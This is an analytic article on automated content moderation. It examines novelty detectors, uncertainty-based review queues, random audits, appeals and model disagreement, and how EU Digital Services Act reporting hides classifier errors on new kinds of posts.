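Ganguly and colleagues report false alarm rates, which they define as the share of harmless texts flagged when the threshold is low enough to catch 95% of harmful ones. The table shows one of T3's two versions.

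| Harmful texts from | T3 | Perspective API | DuoGuard |
|---|---|---|---|
| OffensEval (offensive tweets) | 2.0% | 51.7% | 75.2% |
| Davidson (hateful and offensive tweets) | 3.5% | 10.7% | 61.7% |
| Civil Comments (news comments) | 17.2% | 14.1% | 67.4% |
| AdvBench (harmful requests) | 17.3% | 95.6% | 93.3% |
| XSTest (a test for excessive caution) | 87.6% | 73.8% | 78.1% |

The paper compares T3's 2.0% and 3.5% with DuoGuard's results and calls DuoGuard the best alternative, but Perspective did better than DuoGuard on both sets of tweets. Perspective also beat T3 on Civil Comments.

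The percentages in the table may be rates of missed harmful texts rather than false alarm rates. One test used 250 harmless prompts and 46 harmful ones, and its reported rate of 4.35% matches 2 out of 46 but no whole number out of 250. The rates on another test, OR-Bench, fit its 600 harmful prompts but not its 1,500 harmless ones. If the researchers made the same calculation throughout, the table shows the share of harmful texts that each system missed when it was set to flag 5% of harmless ones.

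T3's results also depend heavily on the setup. In a separate comparison, removing the two measures that use other texts in the batch raised the error rate from about 1–2% to 20–35%. A single new kind of post among thousands of ordinary ones might therefore be harder to detect than a batch of similar harmful texts. Replacing the three language models with a single larger one raised the error rate on OffensEval from 2% to about 40%.

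### Unusual text is often harmless

People write unusual things for harmless reasons, and T3 may wrongly flag them. Most of the tests don't measure this error, because their harmless texts came from the same collections as T3's training data. On OffensEval, for example, T3 had to separate offensive tweets from instructions to chatbots, so a detector that flagged every tweet, harmless or not, would have done very well.

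The multilingual results have a similar weakness. T3, which Ganguly and colleagues describe as trained only on English, separated harmful texts in 14 languages from safe ones with an AUROC of about 0.98. If the safe texts were in English, a detector that flagged all Japanese text would also have scored well on the Japanese part.

OR-Bench comes closest to testing the objection, because it contains harmless prompts that sound dangerous. T3 did well on it, with an AUROC of 0.91 to 0.93. But for this test, the researchers trained T3 on 3,500 prompts of the same kind, so the test prompts were no longer unusual to it. A platform can do this only for unusual posts that it has already collected. In another test, on the WildGuardMix collection, the researchers counted every prompt written to trick a safety system as harmful, even if it was labelled harmless, so flagging odd but harmless text could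 improve T3's score.

Harmful text can also look ordinary. Ganguly and colleagues tested T3 and other methods on pairs of chatbot answers that often differed only slightly, and none did much better than chance at telling the preferred answers from the rejected ones. The researchers acknowledge that T3 works only if its training texts are well chosen and harmful texts look different from them. T3 did better on harmful requests disguised as study questions, with an AUROC of 0.98, but there were only 46 of these requests, and the harmless prompts again came from the same collection as the training data.

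On the mushroom forum, a detector trained on past posts would probably flag a poem about truffles or a newcomer's question in Finnish. The advice to boil mushrooms twice reads like an ordinary cooking tip, so it might well pass. Ganguly and colleagues suggest combining T3 with a reasoning model that handles borderline cases. The reasoning model could clear the poem, but it would never receive the boiling post if T3 scored that post as typical. If T3 did flag the post, a moderator could recognise the danger and write a new rule, which gpt-oss-safeguard could apply to similar posts.

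## Choosing which posts people should review

A moderator can write a rule against a new danger only after seeing an example of it. Large platforms receive far more posts than their moderators can read, so they usually use software to choose which posts moderators review.

In *The Enforcement and Feasibility of Hate Speech Moderation*, Tonneau, Thurgood and colleagues (2026) measured how hard it is to choose which posts people should review on Twitter (now X). Trained native speakers labelled 540,000 tweets from one day in September 2022, and about 0.29% were hateful. No classifier could reliably separate these from tweets that were merely offensive, but classifiers ranked tweets well enough that about half of the hateful ones were among the 3.2% with the highest scores. In a batch of 100,000 tweets, moderators would have to read 3,200 to find about 145 hateful ones, and would miss about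 145 more among the remaining 96,800.

The researchers then simulated moderators working down a ranking that also reflected how much attention each tweet was getting. The simulated moderators, set to the reported staffing level, prevented only 24.5% of users' exposure to hate, averaged over six languages. Preventing 80% in English would have cost about 1.3% of the company's annual revenue, so the shortage of moderators was partly a financial choice. But extra moderators can do little about posts the software ranks near the bottom.

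### The most toxic posts or the least certain ones

Kivlichan, Lin and colleagues (2021), in *Measuring and Improving Model-Moderator Collaboration using Uncertainty Estimation*, compared two ways to fill a queue of fixed size. A toxicity queue starts with the posts that have the highest probability p of being toxic. An uncertainty queue starts with those closest to 50%, using this score:

uncertainty = p × (1 − p)

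The chess comment and the "Android" insult from the earlier example show the difference, alongside a plain threat that the filter scores correctly:

| Comment | Toxicity | Uncertainty |
|---|---|---|
| Plain threat | 0.97 | 0.029 |
| Chess comment | 0.82 | 0.148 |
| Insult | 0.076 | 0.070 |

The toxicity queue puts the threat first and the insult last, so a moderator starts by confirming a label that was already correct. The uncertainty queue puts the two mislabelled comments first.

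The researchers trained BERT on comments from Wikipedia's discussion pages, about 10% of them toxic. They tested it on other Wikipedia comments and on about a million comments from roughly 50 news sites, where only 2.5% were toxic. The news comments covered different topics and contained more new words and disguised spellings. Both sets of comments used the same two labels, so the experiment tested new wording and settings but not new categories.

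They calculated the probabilities in five ways:

- Plain BERT gives one probability per comment.
- Monte Carlo dropout runs BERT ten times, randomly switching off parts of the network each time, and averages the results.
- A deep ensemble averages ten separately trained copies of BERT.
- SNGP modifies BERT to make its uncertainty reflect how far a comment is from the training examples.
- An SNGP ensemble averages several SNGP networks.

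Their main measure of a queue was review efficiency, the share of reviewed comments that the classifier had labelled wrongly. It determines the accuracy of the whole system:

combined accuracy = classifier's accuracy + share reviewed × review efficiency

Suppose a classifier labels 92% of comments correctly. If moderators check 10% of all comments and find errors in 40% of those, they correct 4% of all comments, which raises combined accuracy to 96%. This formula assumes that moderators are always right. The researchers also calculated AUROC after moderators had corrected the comments in the queue.

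The uncertainty queue gave a higher combined AUROC than the toxicity queue at every review capacity tested, from 0.1% to 20% of comments. On Wikipedia, switching to it helped more than any change to the model. The paper reports a gain in review efficiency of more than 30 percentage points, but that can't hold at every capacity, because the toxicity queue caught more errors once moderators read about 15% of comments on Wikipedia and only about 2% on the news sites. The classifiers wrongly flagged more harmless comments than they missed toxic ones, so a long toxicity queue reached many harmless comments with high scores.

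The news comments were much harder for the classifiers. Plain BERT's AUROC without review fell from 0.97 to 0.78. Its accuracy rose from 92% to 96%, because 97.5% of the comments were harmless and a classifier that labels most of them harmless is usually right. A platform that tracked only accuracy would have wrongly concluded that its filter had improved. SNGP, which was designed for unfamiliar inputs, did about as poorly as plain BERT, with an AUROC of 0.77.

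### How much checking is worthwhile

Kivlichan and colleagues took the moderators' capacity as given. Andersen and Maalej (2022), in *Efficient, Uncertainty-based Moderation of Neural Networks Text Classifiers*, asked how large it should be. They had moderators check the least certain texts first and looked for the point where further checking helped much less.

Checking a random 10% of texts corrects about 10% of the errors, while checking the least certain 10% corrects far more. This advantage shrinks as the remaining texts get easier. Andersen and Maalej stopped where the lead over random checking was greatest. Their score therefore reflects an efficient use of reviewers' effort, but reaching the highest possible score would require checking every text.

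They used 40,000 Wikipedia comments labelled toxic or harmless, 50,000 film reviews labelled positive or negative, and 18,846 forum posts on 20 topics. They tested two older kinds of neural network and DistilBERT, a smaller version of BERT. For uncertainty, they compared ordinary softmax probabilities with Monte Carlo dropout, ensembles of five networks, and a method that learns a range of values for each weight instead of a single number. These are the results for DistilBERT with Monte Carlo dropout:

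| Texts | F1 before checking | F1 after checking | Share checked |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wikipedia comments | 94.1% | 99.4% | 23.9% |
| Film reviews | 93.7% | 99.0% | 25.1% |
| Forum posts | 90.4% | 98.6% | 25.9% |

The paper reports that people would need to review 23.9% to 25.4% of the data, slightly less than its table shows. For the older networks, the share was 26% to 36%. Elaborate uncertainty methods made little difference. With softmax alone, DistilBERT reached 99.4% on the Wikipedia comments when people checked 24.5% of them.

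The version of F1 they used equals accuracy when every text gets exactly one label, so the first row can be converted into numbers of comments. Out of 10,000 comments, DistilBERT mislabelled about 590. Moderators checked 2,390 and corrected about 527 errors, leaving 63.

These moderators made no mistakes because the researchers used the correct labels from the dataset. If real moderators got 5% of the 2,390 comments wrong, they would leave about 120 more errors, and accuracy would be 98.2% instead of 99.4%. At an error rate of 22%, checking would bring no benefit. Reviewing a quarter of all posts would also be an enormous workload for a large platform, as Andersen and Maalej acknowledge.

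### Errors that never reach the queue

The 63 remaining errors were in comments that DistilBERT had labelled with relatively high confidence. Andersen and Maalej accept that their method can't find such errors, and Kivlichan and colleagues warn of confident mistakes on reclaimed slurs and on posts that argue against hate. *Identifying Unknown Unknowns in the Open World* (2016) had already attributed many confident errors to training data that doesn't represent what the classifier later receives, as is the case with unfamiliar inputs.

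Suppose a platform receives 100,000 posts in a day, and 1,000 of them are a new kind of abuse. The classifier labels 700 of the 1,000 harmless with high confidence. Moderators read the 2,000 posts it is least confident about. Those 2,000 include none of the 700, so the moderators can find at most 300 posts of the new kind.

Those 300 might be enough to alert the moderators to the new abuse. The queue fails completely when the classifier is confident about every example. MEDLINE's curators avoid this weakness because they choose papers by subject and importance.

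Now suppose the moderators also read 500 posts chosen at random. Each has a 0.7% chance of being one of the 700, so the chance of finding at least one is:

1 − 0.993^500 ≈ 97%

On average, the audit would include three or four confident errors. If the new kind of post were ten times rarer, with 70 confident errors instead of 700, the chance of including at least one would fall to about 30%. The platform would then need to audit about 5,000 posts to bring that chance back to 97%.

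Random audits are one of four common ways to look for errors outside the queue:

| Method | What it can find | Main cost |
|---|---|---|
| Novelty score | Texts unlike the training data, even if their labels are confident | Moderators read odd but harmless posts |
| Random audit | Any error that is common enough | Most audited posts already have the right label |
| Reports and appeals | Errors that someone notices and contests | The harm has already happened, and many complaints are mistaken |
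| Disagreement between models | Posts that several models or prompts judge differently | Several model runs per post |

### A separate novelty score

In the arXiv experiment, using novelty scores was hardly better than accepting every paper. *Uncertainty Estimation for the Open-Set Text Classification systems*, a paper from April 2026, reports better results on a related task. Its method leaves the classifier unchanged and is meant to predict which of the classifier's decisions are wrong, including decisions to reject a text as unknown.

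The classifier in the paper turns each text into a list of numbers and measures how close that list is to the centre of each known category. If the highest similarity is above a threshold, the text gets that category's label. A simple way to measure uncertainty is by the distance from the threshold, with smaller distances meaning more uncertainty. With a threshold of 0.60, a paper at 0.62 is doubtful, but a seismology paper with a similarity of 0.90 to physics looks certain even though the physics label is wrong.

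The paper's method, HolUE, uses two signals. One reflects where the text lies among the known categories, so a text that falls between two categories counts as uncertain. The other estimates how vague or unusual the text itself is. A small neural network learns from past errors how to combine them.

To test each score, the researchers removed the most uncertain texts first, up to half of them, and measured how quickly F1 improved on the rest. A result of 1 means they removed all the errors first, and 0 means the score did no better than chance. The table shows results when the classifier wrongly accepted 10% of unknown texts.

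| Texts | Distance from threshold | HolUE |
|---|---|---|
| Questions from Yahoo Answers | −0.18 | 0.79 |
| News articles | −0.02 | 0.52 |
| Wikipedia articles | 0.36 | 0.85 |
| Requests to a digital assistant | 0.15 | 0.73 |
| Documents by known and unknown authors | −0.10 | 0.36 |

The simple score was worse than chance in three of the five tests. HolUE's lead over the simple score was smaller when the classifier accepted more unknown texts. When the classifier accepted 50% of them, HolUE scored 0.60 on the assistant requests, against 0.59 for the simple score.

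The topic tests were probably easier than moderation. The researchers grouped test texts in fives, which gives the system more evidence than a single post would. HolUE also seems to have been tuned on the same unknown topics that appeared in the final test. In the authorship test, where the unknown authors in the tuning data and the final test were different people, HolUE scored between 0.36 and 0.55. At that level, it is still useful for deciding which posts people should review first, but it would miss many errors.

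### Random audits

An audit's great advantage is that it doesn't depend on the classifier's confidence, but reviewers must read many posts to find each error. In Andersen and Maalej's test on Wikipedia comments, the 7,610 unchecked comments contained about 63 errors, so a random sample of 500 would include about four. For a new kind of post, even a few errors may matter, because they can reveal a problem that reviewers would never see in the queue.

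*Generalized Adversarial Distances to Efficiently Discover Classifier Errors* (Bennette, Dufek and colleagues, 2021) argues that random samples are good for estimating accuracy but may reveal little about rare, confident errors. The paper proposes searching for predictions likely to be overconfident, and this search found errors at a higher rate than the classifier's confidence implied. *Identifying Unknown Unknowns in the Open World* proposes an algorithm that uses people's answers so far to choose where to look next. Such searches can reduce the work of an audit, but they no longer give every post an equal chance of being reviewed.

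The image-sharing platform Pinterest has run daily audits for more than a year. *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy-Violating Content with ML-Assisted Sampling and LLM Labeling* (Dobi, Manickavasagam and colleagues, 2026) describes how Pinterest estimates the share of views that go to rule-breaking posts. A post's chance of selection is roughly proportional to its views multiplied by a risk score from Pinterest's existing classifiers. Pinterest then weights each selected post to correct for its chance of selection, so the estimate isn't biased towards risky posts.

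That design is efficient for measuring known violations but less suitable for discovering new ones. If two posts have the same number of views but risk scores of 0.90 and 0.02, the first is about 45 times as likely to enter the sample. A new kind of abuse that the classifiers score as low-risk would rarely appear. Pinterest's system can also sample without the risk score, which would be better for finding new kinds of abuse.

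A language model labels the sampled posts, which makes the process about 15 times faster and more than ten times cheaper than human review. Dobi and colleagues show that if 0.1% of posts break a rule and the model wrongly flags 0.1% of the others, about half of the posts it flags don't break the rule. Pinterest therefore tests the model against majority decisions by three people and keeps checking its labels. But if the model doesn't recognize a new code word, it will probably label posts that use it harmless in the audit too, so an audit meant to find new categories still needs human reviewers.

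### Reports and appeals

User reports and appeals can reveal a classifier's mistakes without the platform having to guess where it is wrong. The target of the "Android" insult can report it, whatever score the filter gave it, and someone whose chess comment disappears can appeal.

*Accounting for Trust and Safety* (Agarwal, Sohi and Cornelison, 2026), a theoretical paper by three Meta employees, explains how such complaints can establish a minimum number of moderation errors. Appeals can't establish the total number of wrongful removals, because many people never appeal and those who do aren't typical. But suppose a platform removes a million posts, aims for an error rate below 3%, and reverses 47,000 removals on appeal. If the reversals were correct, at least 4.7% of the removals were wrong. The platform exceeded its target error rate unless more than 36% of the reversals were themselves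 mistakes. Confirmed reports likewise set a minimum for the number of violations that the platform missed.

A low number of successful appeals does not prove that moderation is accurate, since a platform can lower that number by rejecting more appeals. Agarwal and colleagues also point out that the classifier, the staff who handle appeals and the auditors may all misread a policy in the same way. If they all treated an unfamiliar insult as harmless, the mistake would not appear in the figures.

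User reports also miss harmful posts that people want to see. At Pinterest, the number of confirmed reports correlated only weakly with the share of views that went to posts violating its rules. A fall in reports is therefore weak evidence that a problem is shrinking.

Moderators can correct a wrongful removal before anyone appeals. In *Think about it like you're a firefighter* (2025), a study of volunteer moderators on the discussion site Reddit, several said they checked filtered posts first so they could quickly restore any removed by mistake. This works in communities where moderators can read everything the filter catches, but not when there are millions of removals a day.

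### Disagreement between models

If several models label the same post differently, at least one is wrong, or the post is open to more than one reading. Wawer and Chudziak (2026), in *Knowing When to Escalate*, created such disagreement with a single small language model, GPT-5.4-Nano. They used five prompts, each directing the model to focus on one of harm, context, community standards, free expression or the law. Under each prompt, the model decided whether to keep or remove a post and explained why.

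The researchers compared the decisions and the explanations. They were most interested in posts with similar explanations but different decisions, because these might involve a conflict of values that more information would not settle. On 1,000 posts, their method had an AUROC of 0.72 for identifying those that divided human annotators most, compared with 0.66 for counting the votes alone and 0.61 for using a single version's confidence rating.

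Disagreement among people is different from classifier error, since a new insult might be clear to everyone who knows it and still be misclassified. All five versions also share the same training, so if it didn't include "Android" as an insult, they may all label the post as being about phones. Models from different companies might give more usefully varied answers, but they could still make the same mistake if their training data ends before the insult appeared. The method also requires five model responses per post, or 5,000 for this small test.

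Yadav (2026), in *Two Uncertainties Are Not One*, tried a much cheaper alternative. For each of 142,658 news comments, Yadav used a single call to a commercial model, costing $0.000025, to get answers to several yes-or-no questions. One asked whether the comment was toxic, and the others asked about more specific features, such as insults, threats and attacks on a group. The model's confidence in its main answer was no better than chance at finding the comments that divided people, with an AUROC of 0.46. Uncertainty across six of the specific questions reached 0.75. On a smaller set of 435 comments, the difference was much smaller, 0.56 against 0.61.

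Using the model's ordinary confidence to choose posts for review, however, did more to reduce the harm from wrong decisions. A platform therefore has to decide whether it wants moderators to settle disputed cases or prevent serious mistakes, because the same queue may not do both well.

In *LLM Performance Predictors*, Bachar, Levi and colleagues (2026) combined several signals to predict when a language model's moderation decision was wrong. The signals were the model's probabilities, its stated confidence, and two special answers it could give when it lacked evidence or the policy was unclear. A simple statistical model learned from past decisions how much weight to give each signal.

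With GPT-4o-mini on a set of English texts, this reduced the number of reviews from 331 to 148. Based on the published scores, it caught about 105 of the model's 150 errors, while the best ordinary confidence score caught about 117. Moderators would have found an error in 71% of their checks instead of 35%, but they would have missed about 12 more errors.

The paper reports that the new method cut costs from $132 to $38, but its formula seems to count the benefit of each caught error twice. Reviews and missed errors alone cost roughly $120 with the new method and over $200 with the ordinary queue. Trusting GPT-4o-mini every time would have cost $127, so at these prices even the better queue saved little. The result would be different if errors cost far more than reviews. On videos in 12 languages, the method reduced costs for some models but not others.

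### Reviewers make mistakes too

In the audit example, the sample has a 97% chance of containing at least one of the new posts, but a moderator may not recognise it. If moderators who don't know the slang recognise only three in ten of these posts, the chance of finding one falls to about 65%. Even trained annotators in the Twitter study agreed only moderately on what counts as hate speech. Having several people review each post independently can reduce random mistakes, but it won't help if none of them knows the slang.

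Moderators may also defer to the classifier. Beck, Eckman and colleagues (2025), in *Bias in the Loop*, asked 2,784 people to check suggested figures for greenhouse gas emissions against tables in company reports. The suggestions supposedly came from AI, and some were wrong. Participants who had to enter the correct figure when they marked an error made fewer corrections and accepted more wrong suggestions than those who only had to mark it. People with favourable views of AI also missed more errors, and a bonus for accuracy had no consistent effect.

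Reading a table is a more objective task than judging an insult, so the effect could be much larger or smaller in moderation. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) cites this experiment along with evidence from medical diagnosis, and notes that deference varies with the task, the interface and how accountable people are. A sensible precaution is to hide the classifier's label until the moderator has decided, much as the librarians who studied MEDLINE listed each paper's concepts before looking at its headings. Moderation software should also make it as easy to reject a label as to accept it.

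### From a reviewed post to a better classifier

Correcting a misclassified post found in an audit fixes only that error. In the example, almost all of the 700 confident errors would remain, and the classifier would make more the next day. To fix the rest, someone first has to notice that the three or four posts in the audit belong together, which is unlikely if each goes to a different moderator who can only click "hateful" or "not hateful". A third option, such as "no rule fits", would let moderators flag a possible new category. The people responsible for the policy can then name it and decide what it includes.

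Bachar and colleagues similarly let the language model answer that the policy is unclear. The post can then prompt a change to the guidelines or be used as an example for retraining. But GPT-4o-mini, one of the models they used, did badly in the earlier test with missing categories, so a platform shouldn't rely on the model alone to flag them.

The next step is to collect and label more examples. Moderators can search for posts with similar wording, including harmless ones, as the Chinese slang experiment did. In the emoji experiment, about 2,000 examples produced most of the improvement. Posts from an uncertainty queue aren't enough, because they leave out the confident errors that most need correcting. If moderators accept a wrong label, the next classifier learns it.

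Andersen and Maalej note that retraining often keeps a classifier from becoming less accurate over time, but doesn't always improve it. A platform should therefore test the retrained classifier on posts that weren't in its training data, and measure its accuracy separately for the new category and the familiar ones.

Finally, the old thresholds may no longer be suitable. Suppose the new abuse makes up 1% of real posts but 20% of the retraining examples, so that the classifier has enough to learn from. A score of 50% that was accurate for the training examples would correspond to a probability of only about 4% on the platform, so removing everything above 50% would delete many harmless posts. The platform needs to recalibrate the scores and set new thresholds on a sample with a realistic mix of posts. It can then run the new classifier on older posts, including those the previous version confidently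 labelled harmless.

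## What the EU's Digital Services Act requires

The European Parliament and Council's *Digital Services Act* (2022) gives people in the EU a legal right to an explanation and an appeal when a platform removes their posts. These users are often the first to notice when a classifier wrongly removes a post, and a platform can retrain the classifier only on errors it knows about. The act has applied in full since February 2024. The European Commission oversees compliance by the largest platforms, those with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU.

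### What happens to one removed comment

The Digital Services Act doesn't require a person to read a comment, such as "White has a strong attack, but black has a threat too" from the earlier example, before a large platform's filter removes it as hate speech. Article 14 requires the platform to apply its rules diligently, objectively and proportionately, with regard for rights such as freedom of expression. The platform must also explain in its terms how it uses algorithms and human review. *Answer given by Executive Vice-President Virkkunen on behalf of the European Commission* confirms that the Act allows automated moderation and sets no specific rules on the resources a platform must devote to moderation.

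Under Article 17, the platform must send the player a statement of reasons by the time the removal takes effect. The statement must give the facts behind the decision, the law or platform rule that the comment supposedly broke, and the ways to appeal. It must also disclose whether software detected the comment and what part it played in the decision to remove it. The player would learn that a program was involved, but probably not that its training data contained no chess talk. The platform doesn't have to disclose the confidence score either.

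Platforms also send a record of each statement, without personal data, to a public database. Trujillo, Tessa and Cresci (2026), in *Disarranged Harmonization of Transparency Reporting by Social Media Platforms*, analysed 630 million records that eight platforms submitted in the second half of 2025. TikTok marked 91% of its decisions as fully automated. Facebook and Instagram marked none that way, although their own reports describe extensive automated moderation. X marked nearly all of its decisions as free of automation yet made practically all of them on the day the content was posted, a combination the researchers consider implausible. So the database can't show how often software makes the final decision.

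The player then has at least six months to complain to the platform, free of charge. This is where the Act guarantees human involvement. Under Article 20, qualified staff must supervise decisions on complaints, and the platform may not make them solely by automated means. That wording doesn't clearly require anyone to judge the comment afresh. It might be enough for a moderator to glance at the label "hate speech" and click "confirm". The experiment with emissions figures showed that people do accept wrong suggestions from software.

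Small companies are exempt from the rules on complaints, but not from Article 17. The mushroom forum would probably have to explain a removal to its members, but not offer them an appeal to a human.

If the complaint fails, Article 21 lets the player take the dispute to an independent body that a national regulator has certified. This costs the player little or nothing, and the platform pays the body's fees if the player wins. The body normally has 90 days to decide, which is faster than most lawsuits but far too slow for a post about next week's election. The platform must cooperate in good faith, but the decision isn't binding, so the comment could stay down even if the player wins. The player can also go to court.

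### Meta's complaint forms

In October 2025, the Commission preliminarily found that people appealing decisions on Facebook and Instagram could not explain why they disagreed or provide evidence. Meta offered changes, and on 30 November 2026 the Commission made them legally binding and gave the company four months to implement them, according to the European Commission's *Commission accepts Meta’s commitments under the DSA to simplify reporting illegal content*.

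Meta will add a text box for the user's explanation and allow up to three attached files, according to The Brussels Times' *EU forces Meta to streamline challenges to Facebook and Instagram moderation* (2026). It will also put the form for reporting illegal content within two clicks, down from between 11 and 20. These changes should help particularly with unfamiliar inputs. The player can explain that the comment is about chess and attach a screenshot of the game, which a reviewer might not otherwise have.

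In *Meta bessert oberflächlich nach*, Ströbele Romero (2026) calls the improvements superficial. The commitments spare Meta a possible fine but leave other problems unsolved, such as unjustified account bans. Camille Hanson, whose business is in Portugal, received an automated message rejecting an appeal against such a ban. The message alone doesn't prove that Meta broke Article 20, because a person could have made the decision.

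### The error rates platforms report

Article 15 requires platforms to publish indicators of the accuracy and possible error rate of their automated moderation. Article 42 requires the largest platforms to break these down by official EU language. The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2024/2835* (2024) added a standard template, which asks for accuracy, precision and recall. The first reports to use it appeared in early 2026 and cover the second half of 2025. Trujillo and colleagues collected the results, including these:

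| Platform | Accuracy | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Facebook | 100% | 96% | 52% |
| Instagram | 100% | 97% | 73% |
| TikTok | 91.8% | 97.6% | 93.8% |
| YouTube, user content | 98.9% | 86.4% | 0.15% |

It would be tempting to rank the platforms by these figures, but they probably don't measure the same things.

Facebook's accuracy of 100% and recall of 52% can both be right if Meta counts every harmless post it leaves alone as a correct decision. Suppose 1,000 out of a million posts break the rules, and a filter removes 520 of them along with 22 harmless posts. Its precision is 96% and its recall is 52%. It has made 502 mistakes in a million decisions, so its accuracy is 99.95%, which rounds to 100%.

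TikTok seems to count differently. According to Global Dating Insights, later checks confirmed 97.6% of its automated decisions as correct, which matches the precision in the table. TikTok's systems also acted on 93.8% of all violating content without human review, according to the same article, and this is exactly the figure TikTok gives for recall. If TikTok calculates recall this way, its "violating content" presumably includes only what the company found. A post that both the software and the staff missed wouldn't count as a miss, so new slang that nobody at TikTok recognised would leave the figure unchanged. TikTok has also changed its definition. In its first report under the Act, TikTok (2023) based its accuracy indicator on users' appeals.

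Taken literally, the recall figures YouTube reported would mean that its systems catch 0.15% of violations in user content and 99.96% of those in advertisements. The gap is so large that it more likely comes from what YouTube counted than from how well the systems work. For example, YouTube may have counted any violation a person helped to remove as a miss for the software.

Meta's error rate depends heavily on the denominator. Meta's *Community Standards Enforcement Report* (2026) gives a worldwide precision of about 91% for Facebook in mid-2026, which means that about 9% of enforcement actions were mistakes. Meta's *Integrity Reports, H1 2026* (2026) reports that less than 0.1% of everything people posted in one quarter was removed incorrectly. Both figures can be true. If people publish 100 billion posts and Meta removes 100 million, 9% of them wrongly, it makes 9 million mistakes, or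 0.009% of all posts. The first percentage is more useful to someone whose post was removed. The 91% precision is lower than the 96% in Facebook's EU report, but the two figures cover different regions and periods, and the worldwide one may include decisions by people.

The European Commission said in March 2026 that the new template made it easy to compare how many moderation decisions platforms make. Trujillo and colleagues found that even a single platform's counts can differ between its own report and the public database. LinkedIn reported about 4 million actions taken on its own initiative under its terms of service, while the database contained 150,000 for the same six months.

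### How an average hides a new category

Even with better definitions, an average error rate can hide frequent mistakes on new kinds of posts, a problem that also affects Meta's comparison of AI with human reviewers. Suppose a platform automatically removes a million posts in six months, and 5,000 of them, or 0.5%, are of a new kind. If 60% of those removals are wrong, the 3,000 mistakes add only 0.3 percentage points to the overall error rate. With a precision of 97.6% on all other posts, the platform would report 97.3% overall.

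The breakdown by language can help if the new posts are concentrated in a small language. If all 5,000 were in Croatian, and the platform removed 10,000 Croatian posts, its precision in Croatian would fall to about 69%. However, only Facebook and Instagram reported figures for all 24 official languages. TikTok, YouTube and Snapchat reported by country, and Pinterest gave neither breakdown. The Act also doesn't require figures for languages that aren't official in the EU, such as Arabic and Hindi, in which open models did badly in the earlier tests.

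If the filter always passes a new insult, its precision doesn't change, and its measured recall falls only if someone finds and labels the missed posts.

The template sorts violations into fixed main categories, such as cyber violence and unsafe products. Platforms may not add a main category, but they can describe a new kind of violation in a subcategory and count it there. The template doesn't require a separate error rate for these violations, but it encourages platforms to describe in words how their error rates vary between groups, so a platform that had measured its errors on new content could publish the result.

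Another limitation is delay. The largest platforms report every six months and have two months after each period to publish, so mistakes that begin on 1 July may not affect the published figures until the end of February.

### How often appeals succeed

Appeals Centre Europe, based in Ireland, is one of the certified bodies that settle disputes. Its first report covers November 2024 to August 2025. More than three-quarters of the decisions in it went against Facebook, Instagram, TikTok or YouTube, according to TechBuzz Ireland's *Appeals Centre Europe’s First Transparency Report Shines Light on Social Media Mistakes*. Some of these were default decisions, made because the platform never sent the content, and they don't establish whether the platform's original decision was wrong.

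Between April 2025 and March 2026, the centre overturned 70% of platforms' decisions to leave reported hate speech online, according to *EU moderation watchdog says social media giants hate taking down hate speech*. The rate was 83% for TikTok, 74% for Instagram, 61% for Facebook and 58% for YouTube. The centre also complained that platforms obstructed its reviews of suspended accounts, where users may have the most to lose.

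The 70% figure covers only hate-speech decisions that users appealed, so it doesn't show how often platforms get such decisions wrong overall. People who take the trouble to appeal are not a random sample, and many of them probably have a good case. Imagine that a platform removes 10,000 posts and 300 of the removals are wrong, an error rate of 3%. If half of the 300 wronged users appeal, but only 1% of the other 9,700 do, there will be 150 justified appeals and 97 unjustified ones. A perfect appeals body would overturn 61% of the decisions it reviewed, about 20 times the platform's error rate.

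The success rates also don't show why the platforms made mistakes. A classifier may have misclassified an unfamiliar insult, a moderator may have been careless, or the platform and the Appeals Centre may have read the same rule differently.

### Should a person check every removal first?

In *Automated Moderation Is Here to Stay*, written for the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, York and McSherry (2026) ask for more human involvement than the Act requires. Their eight recommendations, made in July, include using automated systems to help human moderators rather than replace them, for example by flagging posts for a person to judge. They also recommend that users be able to explain the context when they appeal, and that human moderators decide appeals promptly, whereas Article 20 rules out only fully automated decisions.

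Companies should also disclose when and how they use automation, audit their systems for bias, hold outside suppliers to the same standards, and publish assessments of how their moderation affects human rights. The last two recommendations are that lawmakers should not mandate automated moderation or dictate design choices that favour or disfavour particular expression.

The audits would pay special attention to conflict zones and to languages with little training data, which would partly fill the gap left by the Act's list of official languages. According to leaked documents that York and McSherry cite, Meta's systems for detecting terrorist content wrongly deleted nonviolent Arabic content 77% of the time. They also cite research that found faulty labels in data for Maghrebi Arabic and Kiswahili. The researchers blamed a shortage of annotators who speak the languages, as well as changes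 in the languages themselves, which is the only one of the two causes that involves unfamiliar inputs.

The industry usually replies that platforms are too big for people to check everything. Checkstep's *Who watches the automated watchmen*, a blog post by a former Meta employee, describes a team that handled adult nudity and received reports about more than a million items a day. The author considers automation unavoidable at that volume, but agrees with the foundation's requests for transparency and appeals. Reviewing a million items a day at 30 seconds each would take about 8,300 hours, or more than 1,000 eight-hour shifts, for a single type of violation.

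Reading every post before publication would be impractical. Meta's users publish hundreds of billions of items per quarter, and checking even 200 billion for 30 seconds each would require over 2 million shifts a day. Checking only what the software selects for removal would be a much smaller task. Facebook submitted 184 million statements of reasons in the second half of 2025, or about a million a day, so spending 30 seconds on each decision would take a little over 1,000 shifts a day. That would be expensive, but Meta could probably afford it. More than three-quarters of the statements from Facebook and Instagram concerned accounts, many of which might take longer than 30 seconds to judge.

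The stronger objection is that threats and scams would stay online until a moderator reviewed them. A platform could let software remove those immediately and require a moderator to check first where delay does less harm, such as before suspending a long-established account.
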